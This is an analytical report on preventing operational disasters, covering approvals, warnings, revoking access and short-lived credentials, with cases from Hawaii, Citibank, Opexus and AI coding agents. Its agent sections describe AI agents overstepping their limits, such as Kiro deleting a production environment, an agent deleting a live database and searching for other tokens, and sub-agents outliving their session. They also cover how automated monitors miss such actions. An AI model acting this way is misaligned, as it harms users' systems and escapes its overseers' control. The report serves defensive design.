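Restoring deleted data is enough when the only harm is missing data, a good copy exists, and users can wait for it. Atlassian's customers lost almost no data, but some went two weeks without Jira, Confluence or Opsgenie, a tool companies use to alert staff to urgent problems. Atlassian met its target of losing no more than an hour of data but missed its target for how quickly it would restore service. It has since practiced large restorations, which should shorten the next outage.

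How often mistakes happen matters too. A company can tolerate an 18-hour restoration once every few years. If it deploys a fast agent that makes a damaging error every five days, the same recovery plan would leave its service down 15% of the time.

Backups can't reverse some kinds of harm. When intruders used Twitter's support tools to open the private messages of 36 accounts, Twitter couldn't undo the disclosure. A company that pays the wrong person can ask for the money back or sue, but the recipient may refuse or may already have spent it. GitLab guarded against irreversible effects when it copied its own database for use in staging. It first removed the webhooks, which automatically send messages to customers' other systems, so that a test couldn't trigger them.

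A cap still helps with payments and messages because it limits how many can go out before somebody notices, but it can't undo the ones already sent. To prevent those, a person or another program has to check each action before it happens.

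## Approvals and warnings that did not stop the mistake

On the morning of January 13, 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a missile warning to the whole state during a drill. The software asked him to confirm, and he clicked "yes". The warning could not be taken back once phones had displayed it. Citigroup had more elaborate checks, but they did not prevent two very large mistakes. Three people approved the first, in 2020, and the trader who made the second, in 2022, dismissed hundreds of warnings.

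### The false missile alert in Hawaii

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks. A retired brigadier general wrote the state's report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018).

In the drill, a supervisor phoned the watch room and pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch. The officers on duty then worked through a checklist. They simulated most steps, such as sounding the sirens, but they did use the alert software, choosing a test message that the public would never see.

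The agency had practiced this drill 26 times. The midnight shift ran it without trouble early that morning, and its supervisor decided to repeat it unannounced at the 8 a.m. shift change so the day shift could practice at a difficult moment. The day supervisor thought it was only for the outgoing officers. Both supervisors were in the hallway when the drill began, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii fires man who sent out false missile alert* (2018).

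The supervisor played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer later wrote that he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he opened a menu that listed live and test messages together and selected the live missile alert. The software displayed the same prompt it used before a test, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

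The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators couldn't determine whether he had believed the attack was real or had picked the wrong line from the menu and explained it that way afterward. Wiley notes in the officer's favor that he correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the action, such as "Are you sure you want to send a 'Real World Ballistic Missile Alert'". That would probably have stopped an officer who had clicked the wrong line, but one who thought a missile was coming would have clicked "yes" anyway.

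A second officer could have caught either mistake, but the agency didn't require one to sign off. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC, McGinnis (2018) argued that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert because nobody else on duty believed the threat was real. This is convincing if the second officer had also heard the recording. A colleague who had just walked in and heard from the first officer that a missile was on its way might well have signed.

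The agency let this officer alert the whole state alone, although it knew he had confused drills with real events. Oliveira found that he had done so at least twice and had worried his colleagues for more than ten years. According to Civil Beat, the two cases were a fire test and a tsunami test, and no alert reached the public either time. Some colleagues said they weren't comfortable having him in a two-person team. The agency fired him, but Toby Clairmont, its executive officer until he resigned that month, thought it had set him up to fail. That can be true despite the officer's record, since the recording contradicted itself and the agency had introduced the alert software only in mid-December, with training that many of the staff considered inadequate.

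The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency now requires two officers for tests as well as real alerts. This adds little delay if the second officer is already in the room, but looking for an absent supervisor could use most of the time available to warn the public. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that 12 to 15 minutes would remain after Pacific Command reports a launch, so a 15-second check would use about 2% of that time.

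### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The officer's phone sounded the alert at 8:08, and by 8:09 the governor knew it was false. At 8:12 a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert. He sat there, so another officer took his mouse and canceled it. Canceling stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, but it didn't tell people who had already received the alert that it was false.

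The agency had no message ready for that purpose, although its planning staff had already pointed out that the checklist needed an "all clear". Staff phoned county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. They posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at about 8:20. The governor repeated it at 8:24, and later said he couldn't do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.

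The staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, before sending a correction to phones. Their first call, at 8:26, didn't get through. On the second, at 8:30, everyone agreed within 45 seconds. An official then logged in and wrote the correction, which went out at 8:45.

The agency therefore didn't need anyone's approval to send a missile alert, but it mistakenly thought it needed federal advice before correcting a false one. That mistake added only about four minutes to the delay. Most of the delay came from having to work out a correction procedure during the emergency, and the agency now has a correction template. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

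### Three approvals for one wrong payment

Citibank handled payments to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020 it had to send them $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). It sent about $900 million. Nearly all of the extra money repaid the principal of the loans, most of which weren't due for another three years.

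The interest payment was part of a larger restructuring of the loans. To process it in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff had to keep the principal from leaving the bank. Flexcube sent every payment out as a wire transfer unless somebody overrode that default, as Cadwalader's *When six eyes just aren’t enough* explains. To override it, staff had to check three boxes and enter the number of an internal account, called a wash account, to receive the principal.

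Citibank required three people to approve the payment, a procedure it called "six-eye". A "maker" entered the details, a "checker" verified them, and a more senior "approver" gave the final permission. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes the court's finding that all three "believed — incorrectly" that checking only the "PRINCIPAL" box was enough. The payment went out on August 11, and Citibank discovered the mistake the next day.

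Three approvals are much safer than one only if the approvers tend to miss different mistakes. If each person misses 5% of mistakes (an invented figure) and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same mistake only once in 8,000 times. At Citibank, the checker and the approver shared the maker's false belief, so they had almost no chance of catching the mistake however long they studied the screen, and a fourth approver with the same training would not have helped.

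If the last Flexcube screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, an employee who had never used the software but knew that Revlon's lenders were due $7.8 million would have stopped the payment.

Citibank asked for its money back, and some of the lenders refused. The sums matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, so the transfers looked like a deliberate repayment. A federal district court sided with the lenders, which would have cost Citibank about $500 million, but the ruling was later overturned.

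### A pop-up with 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's UK trading firm, meant to sell $58 million worth of shares. The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* reports that the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units. The software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The firm's automatic limits were either hard blocks, which rejected an order and which the trader couldn't override, or soft blocks, which displayed a warning the trader could dismiss. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes how the trading software showed both in one pop-up. The order produced 711 alerts, 65 hard and 646 soft. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft blocks without scrolling down. At five seconds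 per alert, reading the whole list would have taken almost an hour.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| The firm's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| A trading algorithm received | $189 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader canceled | $1.4 billion |

According to Better Regulation's summary of the regulators' findings, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader canceled the order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that investigated, said the sales still coincided with a sharp fall in some European share indices that lasted a few minutes. The firm's monitoring passed on alerts about the trades too slowly.

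The hard blocks worked whether or not the trader noticed them, but they didn't cover enough. Both regulators criticized the firm for having no hard block on the total value of a basket. Even a $5 billion limit would have rejected this entire order, while allowing one 86 times as large as the trader intended. In 2024 the regulators fined the firm more than £61 million for control failures between 2018 and 2022.

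Firms need some soft blocks because traders sometimes need to place unusual orders. But Citigroup let the trader who had just made the mistake decide whether to proceed, and buried the important fact under hundreds of less important ones. A single line showing that the order was worth $444 billion would have been a much better warning.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in an outage at AWS. The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about whether to blame the agent.

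The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one went ahead without it.

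Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions a user can take on) with "broader permissions than expected". Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts, and users configure what it may do.

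The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that AI tools were involved, though Amazon said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", and both describe an agent with permissions too broad for the task. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the report that nobody else had approved the change. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

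Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system by hand, but that doesn't show the agent was irrelevant. The role allowed Kiro to delete the system, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to do so. An engineer doing the work might have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon doesn't discuss Kiro's choice in its blog post.

We can also infer little about what happened from Kiro's default of requesting authorization, because the engineer may have turned the requests off or approved the deletion. In either case, the only person in a position to stop the deletion was the one who had given Kiro the task and wanted it finished.

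Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours in which customers couldn't check out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon said AI tools were involved in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A senior vice president had written to staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

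### What an approver needs

An approver can stop a mistake only if the request shows what will happen. The approver also has to know enough to see that it is wrong, have time to look, and be able to say no. As a rough formula:

*chance of stopping a mistake = chance that its effect is visible × chance that the approver would recognize it × chance that the approver looks × chance that a refusal holds*

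Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all four are 80%, the approval stops only 41% of mistakes. If any of them is zero, it stops none. Citibank gained little from adding approvers because they raised the chance that somebody would look, but not the chance that anybody would recognize the problem.

| Case | The check | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | The officer confirmed his own choice | A second person who had heard "exercise", and a prompt that identified a live alert |
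| Citibank, 2020 | Three people approved in turn | The total leaving the bank, and an approver who didn't share the false belief |
| Citigroup, 2022 | The trader dismissed a pop-up | The total value at the top, a second person, and time to read 711 alerts |
| Kiro, 2025 | No second approval, by the Financial Times' account | Anyone who had not asked for the work |

It is often difficult to show an approver what effect an AI agent's command will have. In the PocketOS case, a request to run volumeDelete on a long identifier would not have shown that the live database would be lost unless the approval software looked that up. Scripts make this harder because one approval covers everything the script does. Teams at Atlassian had this problem in 2022, when they reviewed a deletion script but not the list of sites it would delete.

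The second condition is that the approver can check the facts independently of whoever proposes the action. The other officers in Hawaii could have been useful approvers because they had heard the recording for themselves. Amazon's engineer was in effect approving an agent's advice about the shopping site, and apparently had no better source than the old wiki the agent had used. For payments, the approver can work from the customer's original instruction and type in the expected total, and the software releases the money only if that matches the payment total. For an agent's changes to a database, the approver can check the target in the hosting company's dashboard rather than in the agent's summary.

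Nobody who was asked in these four cases wanted to refuse, so being able to refuse didn't affect the outcome. It mattered more at Barings, where the settlement staff who could see Nick Leeson's false entries worked for him. An engineer's junior colleague may be in a similar position. An agent may also get around a refusal the way it gets around a banned command, so the refusal has to cover the result, not just the specific action.

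### How people answer an agent's requests

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Amazon's Kiro approved 97.1% of requests in a week of sessions.

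If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve those 97, so an approval rate this high doesn't prove that people are careless. Researchers can measure attention only if they know which requests are dangerous.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

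At this level of attention, the human approvals added almost nothing to the automated review. The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so using both together would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although some of the drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to get that far.

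The study may understate how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no customers or data to lose, and may have assumed that a test environment couldn't suffer real damage. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. But developers four times as attentive as the testers would still have approved almost half of the dangerous commands.

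People do say no to agents in other circumstances. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language, and users see it once, before the work begins. This suggests that the form and number of requests matter more than any general reluctance to interfere. The comparison is loose, though, since many users probably reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they spotted a danger.

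Many users also switch the requests off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission checks; for Kiro, the figure was 13.4%. One Kiro user complained, reasonably, that "constantly approving every read/write/shell action kills momentum". In the same week of data, Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 20,000 actions a day would make 3,160 requests, and a person who gave each one ten seconds would need almost nine hours a day to answer them.

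### What automated reviewers catch and miss

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired after many requests. Fixed rules let through edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted to hijack the agent. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, leaning toward blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review with written reasoning.

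Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | Blocked 8.5% | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, which makes the system tolerable to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidental damage, but it comes from a small sample. With nine misses out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

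In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer sees that this is destructive but takes the user's request as permission. A person can make this mistake too, although the user who wrote the request knows what it meant.

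Later tests used artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had slipped into records of real coding work. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve it. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the reviewer, so the miss rate for ordinary mistakes could be higher or lower.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison is useful because it involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

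The simple model of expected loss from the start of this report can be used to estimate the value of such a reviewer. The agent in that example made a damaging error every five days, which cost £20,000 a day on average. If the reviewer misses 17% of those errors, one gets through about every 29 days, and the average cost falls to £3,400 a day. That is still more than the £2,000 a day for the slower, less reliable person in the example.

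Automated review is weakest when the damage depends on a local fact. The reviewer has time and can refuse, but it has little information about the systems a command affects. Auto mode would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent, because its rules block an agent from searching for other tokens after a login fails. An agent that deletes the right directory on the wrong server, as GitLab's engineer did, is harder to catch, because nothing in the command is suspicious unless the reviewer has been told which server is live. Anthropic has started to supply some of these facts. The reviewer is now told whether there are unsaved changes to code before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code.

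Kiro gained a similar reviewer in November 2026. In a week of use inside Amazon, fixed rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer considered the other 30%. It passed about 2% of those to the user and blocked under 1%. Giri and Raina give no figures for dangerous actions it missed, so their data show that it interrupts people less but not how safe it is.

Fewer interruptions make careful human review more practical. But at those rates, if an agent took 20,000 actions a day, the reviewer would still send the user about 120 requests. Reading them would take two hours at a minute each, which is too much for most people to do closely every day. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production even with auto mode on. To keep this manageable, an organization can require human approval only for a short list of actions, such as deleting a production database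 or making a large payment, and send those requests to someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

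## Access that outlasts the job

Permissions granted for a job should end with it, but they keep working until somebody removes them. On February 18, 2025, the software company Opexus fired two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in a single online meeting. Sohaib lost his access at about the same time, but Muneeb kept his. Prosecutors say Muneeb deleted about 96 US government databases within roughly an hour.

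Opexus, based in Washington, served more than 45 federal agencies and stored some agencies' data on servers in Virginia. Other agencies ran its software on their own servers, so the twins probably couldn't access their data.

### The hour after the firing

The table follows the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026). The times are approximate, and the events are prosecutors' allegations.

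| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires the twins. Sohaib's Windows account stops working |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails, because his VPN access is gone too. Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a production database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
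| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs of database servers after deleting databases |
| 5:14 | Sohaib says, "They're gonna probably raid this place" |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear all the event and application logs on a Windows server |
| 5:52 | The deletions end |
| 6:22 | He begins copying 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his work laptop to a USB drive |

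That works out to one database every 35 seconds. Many of the databases held Freedom of Information Act requests, and some held sensitive investigative files.

Accounts of the timing differ. The U.S. Department of Justice wrote in *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a May 2026 press release, that the deletions took "several hours". Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the incident, found that Muneeb deleted 33 databases while still in the meeting, in addition to one he had already deleted, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Mandiant's finding fits the indictment if the meeting continued for a while after Opexus broke the news.

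Prosecutors also allege that the twins turned to the AI tool whenever they didn't know a database command they needed. The only two questions quoted in the indictment are about clearing logs, and Muneeb had deleted at least two databases before he asked the first one. The published evidence therefore shows him getting help with hiding the deletions, but not with carrying them out. The brothers had master's degrees in computer engineering and earlier hacking convictions, so a gap in their knowledge of one task is a more likely explanation for the questions than TechSpot's, which was that they weren't professional hackers.

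Prosecutors say a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating systems on both men's work laptops three days later. Opexus told customers there was no evidence that the twins had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant found the 1,805 copied files.

Opexus' own investigation concluded that some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told Bloomberg that they had lost every public records request filed in the four days starting February 14. That period begins before the deletions, perhaps because the newest usable backup dated from then. Opexus says it helped customers restore their data. But a year later, Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee that oversees health, education and labor, was still asking the company in a letter whether it had recovered the databases (Senate HELP Committee, 2026).

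### What Opexus knew about the twins

The brothers had abused government access before. In June 2015 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into protected computers, including the government's. Sohaib had worked in IT support at the State Department, where he took passport and visa information on friends, a former employer and a federal agent who was investigating him. The twins had also planned to install a device there for remote access to its systems. It could have kept working after Sohaib's contract ended, even if the department had closed his account promptly.

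The court sentenced Muneeb to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24, each with three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* reports that Muneeb served additional time for repeatedly breaking the terms of his release.

Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023, eight years after that sentencing, and Sohaib the following March. The company said its background checks went back seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. It now checks ten years, which would have covered the 2015 convictions when it hired each brother but would miss 2015 convictions for anyone hired in 2026. A web search for either man's name would also have found news reports of the crimes.

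The convictions came to light when Sohaib needed clearance to work with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the agency's officials found his record and warned Opexus' security chief, before the company called the meeting, that both brothers were insider threats. An Opexus spokesperson later admitted that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner" and said the people who hired the twins no longer worked there.

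Better vetting would have prevented this case, but removing access promptly works on anyone, including an employee with a clean record who becomes angry on the day of the dismissal, whom vetting would miss.

### What the courts have established

Both men denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025. On April 15, 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The plea presumably covers the indictment's two computer fraud counts against him, one for the damage involving the DHS database and one for obtaining the EEOC's information. Neither count requires proof of all 96 deletions. He has since written letters from prison to try to withdraw the plea, TechSpot reports.

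Sohaib signed a plea agreement on the same day, but when the judge asked at the hearing whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered no. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) still allowed prosecutors to use his signed statement of facts at trial, with references to the plea removed, because he had agreed to its use if he backed out.

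A jury convicted him on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. The conspiracy verdict doesn't mean that he deleted a database himself, and prosecutors attribute the deletions to his brother.

Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department first announced that he would be sentenced on September 9, but by July its case page listed only a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, without naming the brother. The court had apparently postponed Sohaib's hearing, and probably neither brother has been sentenced yet.

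### The engineer who came back after five months

Muneeb Akhter used his leftover access within minutes. Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh, a software engineer, still had access months after he resigned from Cisco in about April 2018. He had worked on the rented Amazon servers that ran WebEx Teams, Cisco's software for video meetings and messaging. On September 24, he ran code from his own Google cloud account that deleted 456 of the WebEx Teams virtual machines.

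Over 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts were down for up to two weeks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*, Cisco spent about $1.4 million in employee time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers, but the intrusion didn't compromise any customer data. Ramesh pleaded guilty to intentionally entering the system and recklessly causing damage. He received 24 months in prison and a $15,000 fine.

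Bradbury reports in *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* that Ramesh got in with his Amazon access key. Investigators found searches on his work computer about deleting Amazon servers, and the Google account was in his name and on his credit card. Prosecutors said they were "perplexed" that such an intelligent man had left such an obvious trail. He never explained why he did it.

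Cisco had about five months to cancel Ramesh's key, and a quarterly check of former employees' credentials would probably have found it in time.

### How access survives

One reason is that an engineer usually has several accounts. The company login may give access to email and the office network, while the database, the cloud provider and the code repository each keep their own list of users. An access key like Ramesh's still works after the company login is closed, because the cloud provider checks the key but not whether its owner is still employed.

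Shared passwords are harder to revoke. After his firing, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees to complain that everyone at Opexus used "the same username and password" to reach the databases. He had a grievance, and the FBI was still looking into the claim in 2025. If it was true, a departing employee would still have known a working password after Opexus closed their account. Opexus would have had to change the password at every departure and update every colleague and program that used it. Cutting off Sohaib's VPN did keep him out that evening, because a database password is of little use without a connection to the database.

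Programs have passwords and keys too. An engineer writes a script that copies files overnight, pastes in a key so the script can run unattended, and leaves the company a year later. The script still works, so nobody has a reason to open it, and the key stays in the file for anyone to find, like PocketOS's stored token. An administrator may also be afraid to cancel the key, because that would stop the copying.

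People also make mistakes when they remove access by hand. Suppose an employee has 12 accounts and keys, and the administrator has a 98% chance of correctly removing each one (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If two such employees leave on the same day, the chance rises to about 38%. An administrator working from memory would do worse, because they would also miss any keys they had forgotten.

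Opexus said it had retrained its human resources staff to follow its existing procedures strictly. This may raise the 98% a little. Connecting all 12 accounts to one central identity would help more, because a change in the personnel records would then close them all together. Older systems and personal access keys often aren't connected to a central identity, so somebody still has to find them and either connect or replace them.

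### Why removal has to come before the news

Muneeb made his first deletion about six minutes after Opexus fired him. If the company had closed his access at 5:10, twenty minutes after the firing, he could already have deleted about 24 databases at his average pace. An administrator who waits until the meeting ends to start the checklist is therefore far too late.

The employer should prepare the list beforehand, close everything as the meeting starts, and have somebody confirm that it worked before anyone mentions dismissal. The confirmation should include trying to connect with each account. Closing an account may only prevent new logins, so the administrator also has to end any open sessions. The indictment doesn't make clear whether Muneeb logged in again or used a connection that had never closed.

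Removing access early has drawbacks. An employee who loses access to email ten minutes before an unexplained meeting can guess what is coming, so the two should happen close together. More people also have to know about the dismissal in advance. And most employees would never retaliate, so being locked out without warning can feel like an accusation. A company can soften this by letting the person collect personal files later, with a colleague present. It can also act less urgently with a payroll clerk who has access to one program than with an engineer who can delete every customer's data.

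Someone who resigns chooses when to do it and may work for several more weeks. The company can remove the most dangerous permissions as soon as it receives the notice and leave enough access to finish and hand over the work. Some people expect to be dismissed and act beforehand. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and somebody used it to get into that person's email account. Both men were still employees, so no dismissal procedure could have prevented this.

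### Agents that finish but keep their keys

A key given to an AI agent for a ten-minute task may stay valid for years. Unlike in Ramesh's case, harm doesn't require the original agent to return, because a different agent may find the key months later.

Agents can also start other agents. Suppose a user asks one to check 30 software projects for outdated components. It starts a sub-agent for each project and gives each one a copy of its own token, which covers all 30. The user then closes the main agent, thinking the work has stopped. The sub-agents may keep running, each with access to all 30 projects. Canceling the shared token would stop them, along with any other program that uses it.

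It is safer to give each sub-agent its own token that covers one project and expires no later than the main agent's. If the token issuer records which agent requested each token, the company can stop one sub-agent or the whole group. But the main agent must not be able to hand over its own token instead, so the surrounding software has to keep that token where the model can't read it.

Other agents keep running because nobody remembers them. An employee might set up an agent to read support emails every night and correct customers' addresses, then move to another company. If the agent uses the employee's account, closing that account breaks the agent, and colleagues who depend on the corrections may ask to have the account reopened. If the agent has its own account, it keeps running without anyone reading its reports. When another team changes the database layout, the agent may start writing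 addresses into the wrong column.

A register of agents can help if it gives each one an owner, a purpose and an end date. When the owner leaves, someone else must take over the agent or it is shut down. Employees who can create an agent in five minutes may not bother to register it, but they have a practical reason to if the company issues credentials only to registered agents.

### How short-lived credentials work

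A short-lived credential stops working unless somebody or something keeps renewing it. Suppose an agent needs an hour to correct addresses in a customer database, and its tokens last 15 minutes:

1. Issue: The host, the program that runs the agent, asks a credential service for a token. It identifies the task and proves its own identity, for example through the cloud provider, which can vouch for the machine it runs on.
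2. Scope: The service looks up what this task permits and writes it into the token, in this case reading customer records and changing addresses in one database. It then adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anybody alters the token.
3. Expiry: The token also contains the time at which it stops working. The database checks the signature, the scope and the time on every request.
4. Renewal: Shortly before the token expires, the host requests another. The service checks that the task is still open and that its owner still works for the company. The whole job needs at least four tokens.
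5. Revocation: If the task ends early or the owner leaves, the company tells the service to issue no more tokens. The current one still works until it expires, unless the database also checks a list of canceled tokens.

Checking such a list on every request closes the gap, but it slows the database slightly and makes it depend on another service. Many companies therefore accept the gap and keep token lifetimes short.

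The Opexus timeline suggests how short they would need to be. The table assumes that Muneeb's access depended on such tokens, that Opexus stopped renewing them at 4:50, and that he deleted databases at a steady pace from 4:56. It shows the worst case, in which he received a new token just before 4:50.

| Lifetime of the token | Last moment it works | Databases deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4:55 p.m. | 0 |
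| 15 minutes | 5:05 p.m. | About 15 |
| 1 hour | 5:50 p.m. | About 93 |
| 8 hours | 12:50 a.m. | About 96 |

With a prepared script he could have deleted all 96 in the first minute, so the middle rows may understate the damage. The calculation also assumes that Opexus remembered to stop renewing Muneeb's tokens, but its actual mistake was failing to remove his access. If the service had kept renewing them, even five-minute tokens would have let him work all evening. With short lifetimes, an administrator can update one record instead of finding every key, but a person or an automated process still has to make that update.

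In Ramesh's case, even a much longer lifetime would have been short enough. A 90-day key that only current employees could renew would have expired by the end of July, almost two months before he used it.

### What expiry cannot prevent

Until a token expires, its holder can do everything it permits. An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day takes about 208 in 15 minutes, and one wrong action may be enough to cause serious damage. PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, which is shorter than any practical token lifetime.

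Some actions also have effects that outlast the token. An agent with a ten-minute administrator's token can use it to create a permanent account or schedule a command for next month. The people who set the token's scope therefore have to exclude creating credentials and scheduled jobs, or require approval for both. The same restriction has to cover sub-agents, which the agent could otherwise use to get around it.

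A company cannot take back information that someone has copied. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords for the EEOC's public portal from Opexus' network and tried them on other websites. He allegedly got into hundreds of email accounts and, on December 1, 2025, more than nine months after his firing, booked a flight with a victim's airline miles. Closing all his Opexus accounts after he copied the passwords would not have stopped this, because the passwords worked on other sites where people had reused them. Companies can avoid storing readable passwords by keeping only a scrambled form that lets them check a login.

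The host has to prove its identity each time it renews a token. If it does so with a permanent secret saved in a file, an agent that finds the file can request new tokens indefinitely, so the company still has a long-lived key to protect. Having the cloud provider confirm the machine's identity avoids the stored secret, but an agent that can make the request itself can still get new tokens.

Very short token lifetimes make agents heavily dependent on the credential service. With five-minute tokens, 1,000 agents working around the clock need at least 288,000 renewals a day, and if the service fails, all of them lose access within five minutes. An agent that has moved 6,000 of 10,000 records when its token expires may leave the customer database in a worse state than if it had never started, so the software should make such changes all at once or be able to resume them safely.

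## How AI agents compare with human insiders

"Low competence" no longer describes the best AI agents. By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades and finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person days. The model behind the PocketOS deletion could probably have explained why engineers check a volume's contents before deleting it.

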